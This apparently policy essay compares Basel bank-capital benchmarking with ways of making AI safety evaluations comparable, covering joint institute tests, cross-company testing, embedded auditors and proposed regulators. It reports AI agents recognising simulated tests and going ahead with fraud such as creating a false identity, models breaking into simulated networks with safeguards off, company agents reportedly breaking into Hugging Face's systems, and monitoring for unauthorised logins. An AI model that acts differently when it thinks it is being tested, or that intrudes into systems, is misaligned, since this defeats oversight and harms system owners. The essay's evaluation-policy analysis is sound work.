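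In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on a backstop called the output floor. A bank must use its own figure for risk-weighted assets or 72.5% of the figure from a standard method that regulators prescribe, whichever is higher. The table shows three banks for which the standard method gives a figure of 100.

| | Bank's own figure | 72.5% of the standard figure | Figure the bank must use |
|---|---|---|---|
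| Bank A | 50 | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| Bank B | 65 | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| Bank C | 90 | 72.5 | 90 |

If banks have to hold capital worth 8% of the final figure, Bank A needs 5.8 instead of 4. The floor limits how far a lenient model can lower the figure, so the gap between Banks A and C shrinks from 40 to 17.5. But Banks A and B now report the same figure, even if A's loans are safer.

Most of what is known about the floor's effects concerns its cost. The Basel Committee's *Basel III Monitoring Report* (2026) estimates that the full package of reforms, including the floor, would raise the minimum core capital of large international banks by 1.7%. For the other banks in its sample, the floor alone would add 3.6%, but other changes would reduce the total increase to 0.8%. Walker's *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* (2025) puts the average rise in EU banks' risk charges at 8% by 2033.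 These are projections, and none measures whether banks' capital ratios have become easier to compare.

It is too early to tell, because governments have introduced the floor slowly and differently:

| Jurisdiction | Timetable for the output floor |
|---|---|
| Basel Committee | Full 72.5% by 2028, after a delay during the Covid-19 pandemic |
| European Union | 50% in 2025, rising to 72.5% in 2030; some temporary relief until the end of 2032, and possibly 2036 |
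| United Kingdom | Starts in January 2027, two years late; full floor by January 2030 |
| United States | No general floor in the March 2026 proposal |

The British dates come from Eurofi (2026) and the consultancy KPMG. The American proposal is less of a retreat than it looks, because it would also stop banks from using their own models for most risks other than trading. Banks could still use their models for trading risks, and the standard method could sometimes cap a bank's figure instead of setting a minimum.

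The French regulator still wants permanent changes to the output floor, while supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands are resisting, according to *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU’s output floor* (Wilkes, 2026). *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026) reports that making the temporary relief permanent would reduce banks' requirements more than the other options under discussion. Arnal and Lannoo, who defend the floor, warn that a series of small exceptions could slowly erode it. Even without further changes, the EU will reach the full floor 17 years after the exercise with 32 banks.

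### What AI can borrow from banking

AI companies could copy the 2013 exercise without changing their safety frameworks. A central body would give several companies' safety teams access to the same model and test results. Each team would rate the model under its own framework, without seeing the others' ratings. If OpenAI's team rated it "High" and Google DeepMind's team found that it had reached no critical level, readers would learn something about how the two scales relate. If the teams rated a dozen models this way, readers could also see whether one company was consistently stricter or whether the companies ranked the models in different orders.

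The teams might be more careful than usual if they knew that outsiders would compare their answers. The central body could reduce this problem by having companies mix the shared cases with their ordinary ones.

The output floor is much harder to copy. Banks have long records of defaults to check their estimates against, and they still disagreed most where defaults were rare. AI companies lack such records for catastrophes, and they have no agreed standard method to produce the figure from which a 72.5% floor would be calculated. A percentage would also mean little on most AI tests, because a model that completes 72.5% as many attacks as another does not necessarily pose 72.5% as much risk.

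A shared minimum test, like the proposed cyber floor, does not require the percentage. Regulators would have to agree on the test, but not on a common scale of risk.

### Joint tests by government institutes

Government AI institutes have begun running shared tests through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network's second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) reports that the network released the third exercise's results in July 2025.

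In one part of the third exercise, the UK's AI Security Institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two models, called E and F, on hacking tasks. They first agreed on a common setup: ten attempts at each task, a budget of 2.5 million tokens and the same tools. Each then changed different settings to see what mattered. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe the results:

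| What the institutes changed | Effect on success |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Largest effect: Model E solved about 68% of tasks on one and 11% on the other |
| Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is | Higher settings hurt Model E but had little effect on Model F |
| Wording of instructions | No significant effect |
| Removal of one software tool | No significant effect, because the models usually found a way around it |
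| Token budget of 5 million instead of 2.5 million | Almost no improvement for Model E on the harder benchmark |

On the easier benchmark, Model E's average score fell by 39% as the institutes raised the temperature from the lowest setting to the highest. Two assessors who tested the same model on the same tasks at different temperatures could therefore have reported quite different abilities.

The finding on token budgets seems to conflict with the AI Security Institute's later work, in which models did much better with 100 million tokens than with 10 million. This is probably because Model E was not good enough to use the extra tokens. It ran out of tokens in 81% of its failures on the harder benchmark, but it often repeated the same plan. A setting that makes no difference to one generation of models can matter a great deal to the next, so assessors have to repeat such checks.

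On about half the tasks in the easier benchmark, the same model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. If an assessor had tried each task only once, the recorded result for many of these would have depended on luck. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

This design measures the effect of each setting, but it does not show how far the institutes would have diverged if each had chosen its own setup, which is the question the Basel Committee asked of banks.

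### Language and scoring

The other part of the exercise tested whether two different agents, Models A and B, would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. Singapore's institute ran 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and the participating institutes scored the results in the languages they knew. Depending on the language, Model A behaved safely in about 33% to 57% of tasks and Model B in 14% to 35%. English results were slightly better on average, but only because of Model A.

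Some of the variation may have come from translation. If a translator changed a name in a task but not in the accompanying software tool, the tool could fail. Each figure also came from a single run, and a difference of two percentage points amounted to only about three tasks.

The institutes had two other AI models score the same results as the human reviewers. One disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in a total, but the AI scorers were usually more lenient than the humans, except in Mandarin Chinese, where both were stricter.

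Many disagreements concerned what counted as safe. Some agents began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. Human reviewers failed these agents because they had partly complied, while some AI scorers passed them because they had not finished. People also disagreed with one another, such as about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such cases before testing begins. In a later joint test on data leaks, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) again warned that differing opinions about a task could make human and automated scores inconsistent.

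A mistake in a shared test can also affect every assessor's results. The instructions for one hacking task gave the wrong name for a file, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's, so the faults may have lowered Model F's results more. If three institutes had used this test independently, their results might have agreed closely but all been too low.

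### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the models' safeguards relaxed. They published the results that August as *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025). Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated misuse more readily than its own models did. OpenAI found that its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, resisted some attempts to get around their safety training better than Anthropic's models did.

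OpenAI also tested how often models invent facts. Anthropic's models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. Which company's models did better depends on how the assessor scores a refusal. Suppose Model X refuses 70 of 100 questions, answers 25 correctly and gets 5 wrong, while Model Y answers all 100 and gets 30 wrong. Model X makes far fewer mistakes, but Model Y gives 70 correct answers to Model X's 25.

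Cross-testing can show whether a company's good results depend on its own choice of tests. If Company A's models look safer on A's tests and Company B's look safer on B's, the tests probably favour their makers. If A's models look safer on both sets of tests, the evidence that they are safer is stronger. The 2025 results were only a rough comparison because each company knew its own models better and had fuller access to them.

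### The UK's simulated networks

A single outside assessor can avoid some of these problems by testing every company's models itself. The AI Security Institute does this with its simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, so readers could compare its results for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview.

Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the better defended network, Zero Energy, in every completed run. Zero Energy is the institute's hardest range and has no deliberately planted way in. Both models worked without human help and did original security research. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The institute, an outside body using its own test, concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models.

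The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The comparison with Sol is fair only if Sol had the same advantage. The results are strong evidence of what the Astra models can do, but they do not show how often a criminal using the public version would succeed.

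### One model, two scores

Even a test with fixed tasks can give one model two very different scores. ARC-AGI-3 measures how well an AI system can work out what to do in unfamiliar interactive environments. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes results from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup. Fable therefore did better than Astra on the standard setup, although Astra had the highest score overall.

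Assessors can use the standard setup to compare models without adjusting the test for any of them. The adapted setup shows how much a model can do with help, which matters more for dangerous abilities because a determined attacker will also adapt the tools to the model.

Companies also have more incentive to score well on some tests than on others. A company wants a high score on a reasoning test and will pay engineers to improve the setup. But a high score on a test of hacking or weapons knowledge may delay a release, so the company has less reason to try. Assessors could address this by requiring both results and specifying how much effort must go into the adapted setup.

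Using more than one benchmark also helps. Model E scored 68% on the easier hacking tasks but 11% on the harder ones, so someone who saw only one score would have thought it either a capable hacker or a poor one.

### Tests that become too easy

When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, frontier models scored below 1%. Eight months later, one had reached 100% with the adapted setup, so the test, like ExploitBench, could no longer measure further progress.

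Assessors can replace an old test and still compare results over time if they run both the old and new tests on some of the same models. Suppose Model X scores 60% on the old test and 5% on the new one, while Model Y scores 90% and 40%. If a later model scores 45% on the new test, it would probably have scored above 90% on the old one.

A shared test is also especially vulnerable to leaks, because every additional assessor with a copy could release it. A model might then see the answers in training, as OpenAI suspected had happened with ExploitBench. The institutes could keep a common pool of secret tasks and use only some of them each time, but that would make it harder for outsiders to spot mistakes like the wrong file name.

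### Models that recognise a test

An AI model might behave differently because it is being assessed, whereas a borrower in a Basel exercise does not change its behavior because a bank is rating it. In the institutes' English tests, Seah and colleagues found at least two cases in which Model A seemed to notice that its environment was simulated, and five for Model B. In one case, an agent was asked to create a false identity and use it to apply for a US Social Security number. It went ahead, describing the task as an exercise and advising the user to use such simulations responsibly.

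That agent may have been more willing to do harm because it thought nothing was at stake, so the test could have made it look more dangerous than it was. Seah and colleagues attribute many of the cases to unrealistic tools, which assessors can improve.

Recognition also makes comparisons between models less reliable, because one model may recognise a test that another does not. Suppose Models X and Y both comply with 20% of harmful requests in ordinary use. In the test, X recognises half of the requests as artificial and refuses all of those, but complies with 20% of the rest. Y recognises none. X's measured rate is then 10% and Y's is 20%, although the two are equally dangerous.

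Assessors can change names, files and other details to make a reused test harder to recognise, but a capable model may still detect the pattern. So they also need evidence from ordinary use, such as records of what a company's agents did. Assessors placed inside companies could examine these records to check whether a model that refuses a harmful request in the shared test also refuses similar requests during real work.

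## Shared auditors and a body that settles interpretation

An assessor who works inside an AI company can watch its models do ordinary work, where they have fewer cues that they are being tested. The assessor also needs a standard to judge the company by, either the company's own rules or rules that apply to every company. If a common rule is unclear, someone has to decide what it means.

### Why checking a company's own rules is not enough

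Suppose Companies A and B both promise to catch AI agents that log in to outside systems without permission. Company A monitors every agent and aims to catch 85% of such logins. Company B has staff review a random 2% of its agents' sessions. An auditor plants 1,000 simulated logins at each company. Company A catches 900, and Company B's staff find 20, as expected from a 2% sample.

If the auditor checks each company against that company's own rules, both pass, even though they share an auditor who uses the same method at both. Similarly, two companies with very different limits can both earn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

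Now suppose a common rule requires every company to catch at least 90% of unauthorised logins. Company A just passes and Company B fails, so readers can compare them. But companies can still interpret "unauthorised" differently. The auditor plants another 200 logins, in which an agent uses a password it found in a public document. Company A's monitor flags none of them, because the company thinks anyone may use a public password. If these logins count, Company A has caught only 900 of 1,200, or 75%.

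| What the auditor checks | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own rules | Passes | Passes |
| The common rule, if public passwords don't count | Passes with 90% | Fails with 2% |
| The common rule, if public passwords count | Fails with 75% | Fails with 2% |

One auditor might count the public passwords and another might not, so Company A's result could depend on which auditor it hired. A body that settles interpretation would give all auditors the same answer.

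Accounting already has such a body, the IFRS Interpretations Committee, which considers questions about how to apply international accounting standards and publishes its conclusions. An AI body could work similarly. An auditor unsure about public passwords would send in the question without naming the company, and the body would publish an answer and the date from which auditors had to follow it. If each audit report listed the rulings it relied on, readers could tell whether a company's result had changed because its safeguards had changed or because of a new ruling.

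### The White House accord

The one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, mainly provides for checks of companies against their own rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls it deliberately light-touch. Besides the internal controls, external auditor and board committee, the accord requires each company to have an internal team that makes sure the controls work, according to WebIndia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The controls must cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking into systems. The board committee must make sure the company fixes any problems the team or the auditor finds.

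The external auditor must check whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. The accord sets no common audit method and names nobody to settle disagreements between auditors. A board committee could settle a dispute inside its own company, but its decision would not bind the other five companies. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices, so common rules could follow. They also accepted that governments might eventually make these commitments law.

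*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that nobody has announced a way to enforce the accord. Rugaber and colleagues reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it. *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objects that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Two signatories, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start.

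Even an auditor who checks only whether a company follows its own rules can be useful. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives pushed for faster testing, that the tests went ahead without appropriate security checks, and that the company ignored staff concerns months before its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. If OpenAI's rules required those checks, an outside auditor could have reported the omission to a board committee without going through the executives.

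### What the December deadlines leave open

On 3 December the six companies met the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs. They agreed that by 31 December they would hire auditors and announce a timetable for their technical controls, as Stan reports.

The new commitments are themselves open to interpretation. The White House said the companies would "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This could mean that both the team and the auditor will monitor safety, or that only the auditor will. Stan's list of deadlines gives that job to the internal team and includes hiring an auditor without specifying the auditor's role. An auditor who monitors model safety has to judge whether a model is dangerous, while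 the September text only requires the auditor to judge whether the company's controls work as the company intended.

The companies also promised to have "minimum internal standards" for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. The phrase could mean one minimum for all six companies or a separate one for each. The word "internal" suggests separate minimums, which would let Companies A and B in the example keep their different targets.

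The order of the deadlines is also a problem, because companies must hire auditors a month before they have to finish the standards that the auditors will check. Board committees will aim to review compliance by 31 January, but the auditors have no deadline to report, so a committee may conclude that its company complies before the auditor has finished. The task force could clear up these points because it deals with all six companies, but following its answers would be voluntary, like the accord itself.

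### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have already let outside assessors work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff members would have access similar to its own employees'. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, which builds tools for examining models' behaviour; and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally.

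| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope that OpenAI agrees with each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto a report | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI can only ask assessors to delay publication, but an assessor that wants to keep its access has a reason to agree. If a report appears three months late, the company may already have replaced the model the report describes.

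Anthropic compares the METR staff to bank examiners who work at the bank they supervise. The METR staff may see as much as an examiner does, but METR can only publish what it finds and try to persuade Anthropic to act, whereas bank examiners work for public authorities that can order a bank to change its practices.

Most of the assessors' reports will be hard to compare because they cover different subjects. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, for example, lists an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. A report on those subjects cannot show whether OpenAI protects its models from theft better than Anthropic does. OpenAI has also previously let outside assessors "apply their own methods" to reach a conclusion about a particular ability. This freedom helps assessors find problems the company has not thought of, but it makes their conclusions harder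 to compare.

METR is in the best position to compare the two companies because it works at both, but it may have more access at one than at the other. Suppose Companies A and B each have ten serious weaknesses, spread evenly across their work. If METR can examine 80% of the work at Company A and 40% at Company B, it will find about eight weaknesses at A and four at B. A reader who saw only the totals would think Company B was safer.

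METR has already tried a more uniform approach. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared private information about what the models could do, how they used and monitored AI internally, and how fast AI was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company and then one public report. It designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, without waiting for new releases.

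The companies had to approve any private information before METR could publish it. If Company A let METR publish how often its monitors failed and Company B did not, METR would know which company's monitors were better, but readers would not. Companies could prevent this by agreeing in advance on a short list of results that none of them may withhold. They could still protect details that could help an attacker.

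Assessors can also make a single company's claims easier to judge. In 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report on its own models. Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, answered questions in writing and let it interview key employees. METR tried to mark where its conclusions relied on this private evidence, so readers could see which ones they had to take on trust.

### Whether companies act on outside findings

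An assessor can find a danger and publish the finding without any effect on the company. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for public evidence of what happened after such findings. It collected 449 reports on frontier AI that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

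The reports contained 1,120 findings. The researchers classed 211 of them as evidence of a possible danger from an identifiable model or developer, based on the kinds of danger that developers' own safety frameworks describe. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company to 154 of the 179 (86%). To count, a response had to describe a measure, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly link it to the finding.

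The public can confirm that companies responded to 14% of the significant findings, but the true share may be higher. A company may fix a weakness quietly so that attackers don't learn about it, or fix it without crediting the outsider who found it. If companies had quietly fixed half of the remaining 154 problems, the share would be 57%. Nobody outside the companies knows which figure is closer to the truth.

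Governments did not often intervene either. The researchers documented an effect on policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

The Belfer Center study also compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It recommends similar formal procedures for AI, which would require companies to respond to findings and someone to check that they have fixed the problems. The accord partly does this by making a board committee responsible for ensuring the fixes are made. But the committee belongs to the company, and the accord does not require it to tell the public what it did. If each company had to publish a reply to every serious finding within, say, 60 days, outsiders could at least tell whether it had fixed the problem or refused to.

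The study ended before the embedded assessors began work. Assessors who stay inside a company can follow up on problems they reported earlier, so companies may respond to these assessors more often.

### Who should choose the auditor

Companies disagree about how outside audits should work. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy proposals of five developers.

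| Company | What it proposes for outside checks |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Independent assessors, assigned to companies at random, and an agency that can test models and block a release |
| Google | Annual audits by established audit firms, which would at first check whether a company followed its own process |
| OpenAI | Independent audits under state law, and a federal centre that tests models |
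| Microsoft | Outside testing as part of a licensing system |
| Meta | No mention of external audits; Meta also opposes review before release |

By signing the accord, Meta agreed to hire an external auditor, even though its own policy statement does not require one. Google proposes starting with the least comparable type of audit, which may be practical because established firms have long experience checking procedures and much less experience testing AI models.

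Random assignment keeps companies from choosing a lenient auditor. Suppose three audit firms are equally competent, but only one would ignore the public passwords in the earlier example. Company A could hire that firm every time. Under random assignment, Company A would get that firm in only a third of its audits, and the firm would gain no business by being lenient. But the result of each audit would still depend on which firm was assigned until somebody settled whether public passwords count.

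### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a body that could take on this work, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. As of late September, the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

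The companies based their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates US brokerage firms but gets its authority largely from the government.

| | FINRA | Planned authority for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokerage firms that deal with the public | Three companies are planning it, and no law requires others to join |
| Government oversight | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it and approves most of its rules | None |
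| Enforcement | It can fine, suspend or expel firms | The companies have not set out its powers |

A brokerage firm that FINRA expels can no longer do most of its business with the public, but an AI company that left the new authority, or was expelled from it, could go on selling its models. Expulsion would harm the company only if customers, insurers or governments required membership.

A brokerage firm that disagrees with a FINRA penalty can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. An AI authority without government oversight would need another way to handle appeals. Otherwise its members would judge disputes about rules they had written themselves.

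The companies originally wanted federal oversight. According to Stan, that plan stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration. Google proposes a Federal AI Regulation Organization, which is closer to the FINRA model than the planned authority is. The industry would fund it and the government would supervise it, although developers would certify their own models before a major release.

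The new authority could still make audit results easier to compare. If it certified only auditors who used a common method, companies could no longer get a better result by hiring an auditor with an easier test. Its staff could also publish rulings on unclear phrases and update the tests quickly, without waiting for Congress.

Companies have reasons to interpret the rules leniently, though. They hire the auditors, and if they controlled the authority, they would also influence which auditors it certified. A strict auditor could then lose its certificate as well as its clients. Companies could also write rules that suit their own systems. Suppose the authority required every company to run a monitoring system that costs $50 million a year. Google could afford it, but a small competitor might have to leave the market, even if its models were safe.

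Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg has also criticised it. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center goes further and argues that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies can reduce the harm, as Duball reports. Liability matters for interpretation too, because a court that awards damages has to decide whether the company was careful enough. But courts rule on one case at a time, after the harm has happened.

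Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the accord, but reports of the plan do not name them among its founders. Their auditors might therefore follow different rules from those auditing Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon signed the Seoul commitments but not the accord.

### A public testing centre and its independence

A government body could do the same work without owning a stake in the companies. One candidate in the United States is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI. OpenAI wants the centre, which its proposal calls by its earlier name, CAISI, to be the government's main body for testing models. The proposal does not address whether the centre should be able to stop a release. Anthropic wants an agency with that power.

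A public body can have other reasons to bend a rule. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said in November that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices, although the centre is supposed to be an independent division. The article raised concerns about the centre's independence.

Some contact between the centre and the White House is reasonable, because elected leaders are responsible for national security and need to know what dangerous models can do. The danger is that officials could informally influence test results. Suppose the centre's scientists find that a model can break into well-defended networks, and the White House wants the model released because a foreign rival is catching up. The president could openly decide to allow the release, and voters would see both the test result and the decision. But if an official instead persuaded the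 scientists to call the result inconclusive, both would be hidden from voters. A law could protect the centre by requiring it to publish its findings, except for details that would help an attacker, before anyone decides what to do about them.

The White House would have less influence over the companies' planned authority, but the authority's own members would have more. Neither arrangement guarantees neutral interpretation, so it matters whether outsiders can see the reasons for a ruling and appeal it.

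### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed giving a public regulator legal power. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in who would set the standard and how directly the government would be involved in testing.

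| Proposal | Who would set the standard | How testing would work |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan, revised version) | No binding federal safety standards | Federal evaluation system |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | The government, at least in deciding which advanced models to approve | Evaluations, with approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The government, which could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside AI companies |

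Under the FRONTIER Act, companies would have to work out from the regulator's decisions how much danger is too much. If the regulator blocked a model and explained why, other companies would learn something about the limit. If it blocked nothing for two years, they would not know whether all their models were safe enough or the regulator was lenient.

The MONITOR Act would produce more decisions, because every advanced model would need approval. The regulator would have to judge borderline cases as well as obvious dangers. Its approvals could gradually form a common interpretation, but only if it published its reasons. A company could not learn from a list of approved models whether the regulator had accepted its test, its safeguards or its argument that the risk was small.

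The SAFE AI Act would come closest to the system of bank examiners Anthropic mentions, because the evaluators inside the companies would work for the government. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so courts would help interpret the rules. A court and the regulator could disagree, for example if a jury found a company liable for a model the evaluators had considered safe.

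None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. California could therefore fine a company under SB 53 for breaking its own safety framework, even if the company had satisfied the federal regulator. Keeping these state laws protects people in states that want stricter rules, but it leaves more than one authority to interpret a company's duties.

The SAFE AI Act has only one Republican backer so far, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. Even if it passed into law in January 2027, government evaluators might not begin work inside the companies until July 2028.
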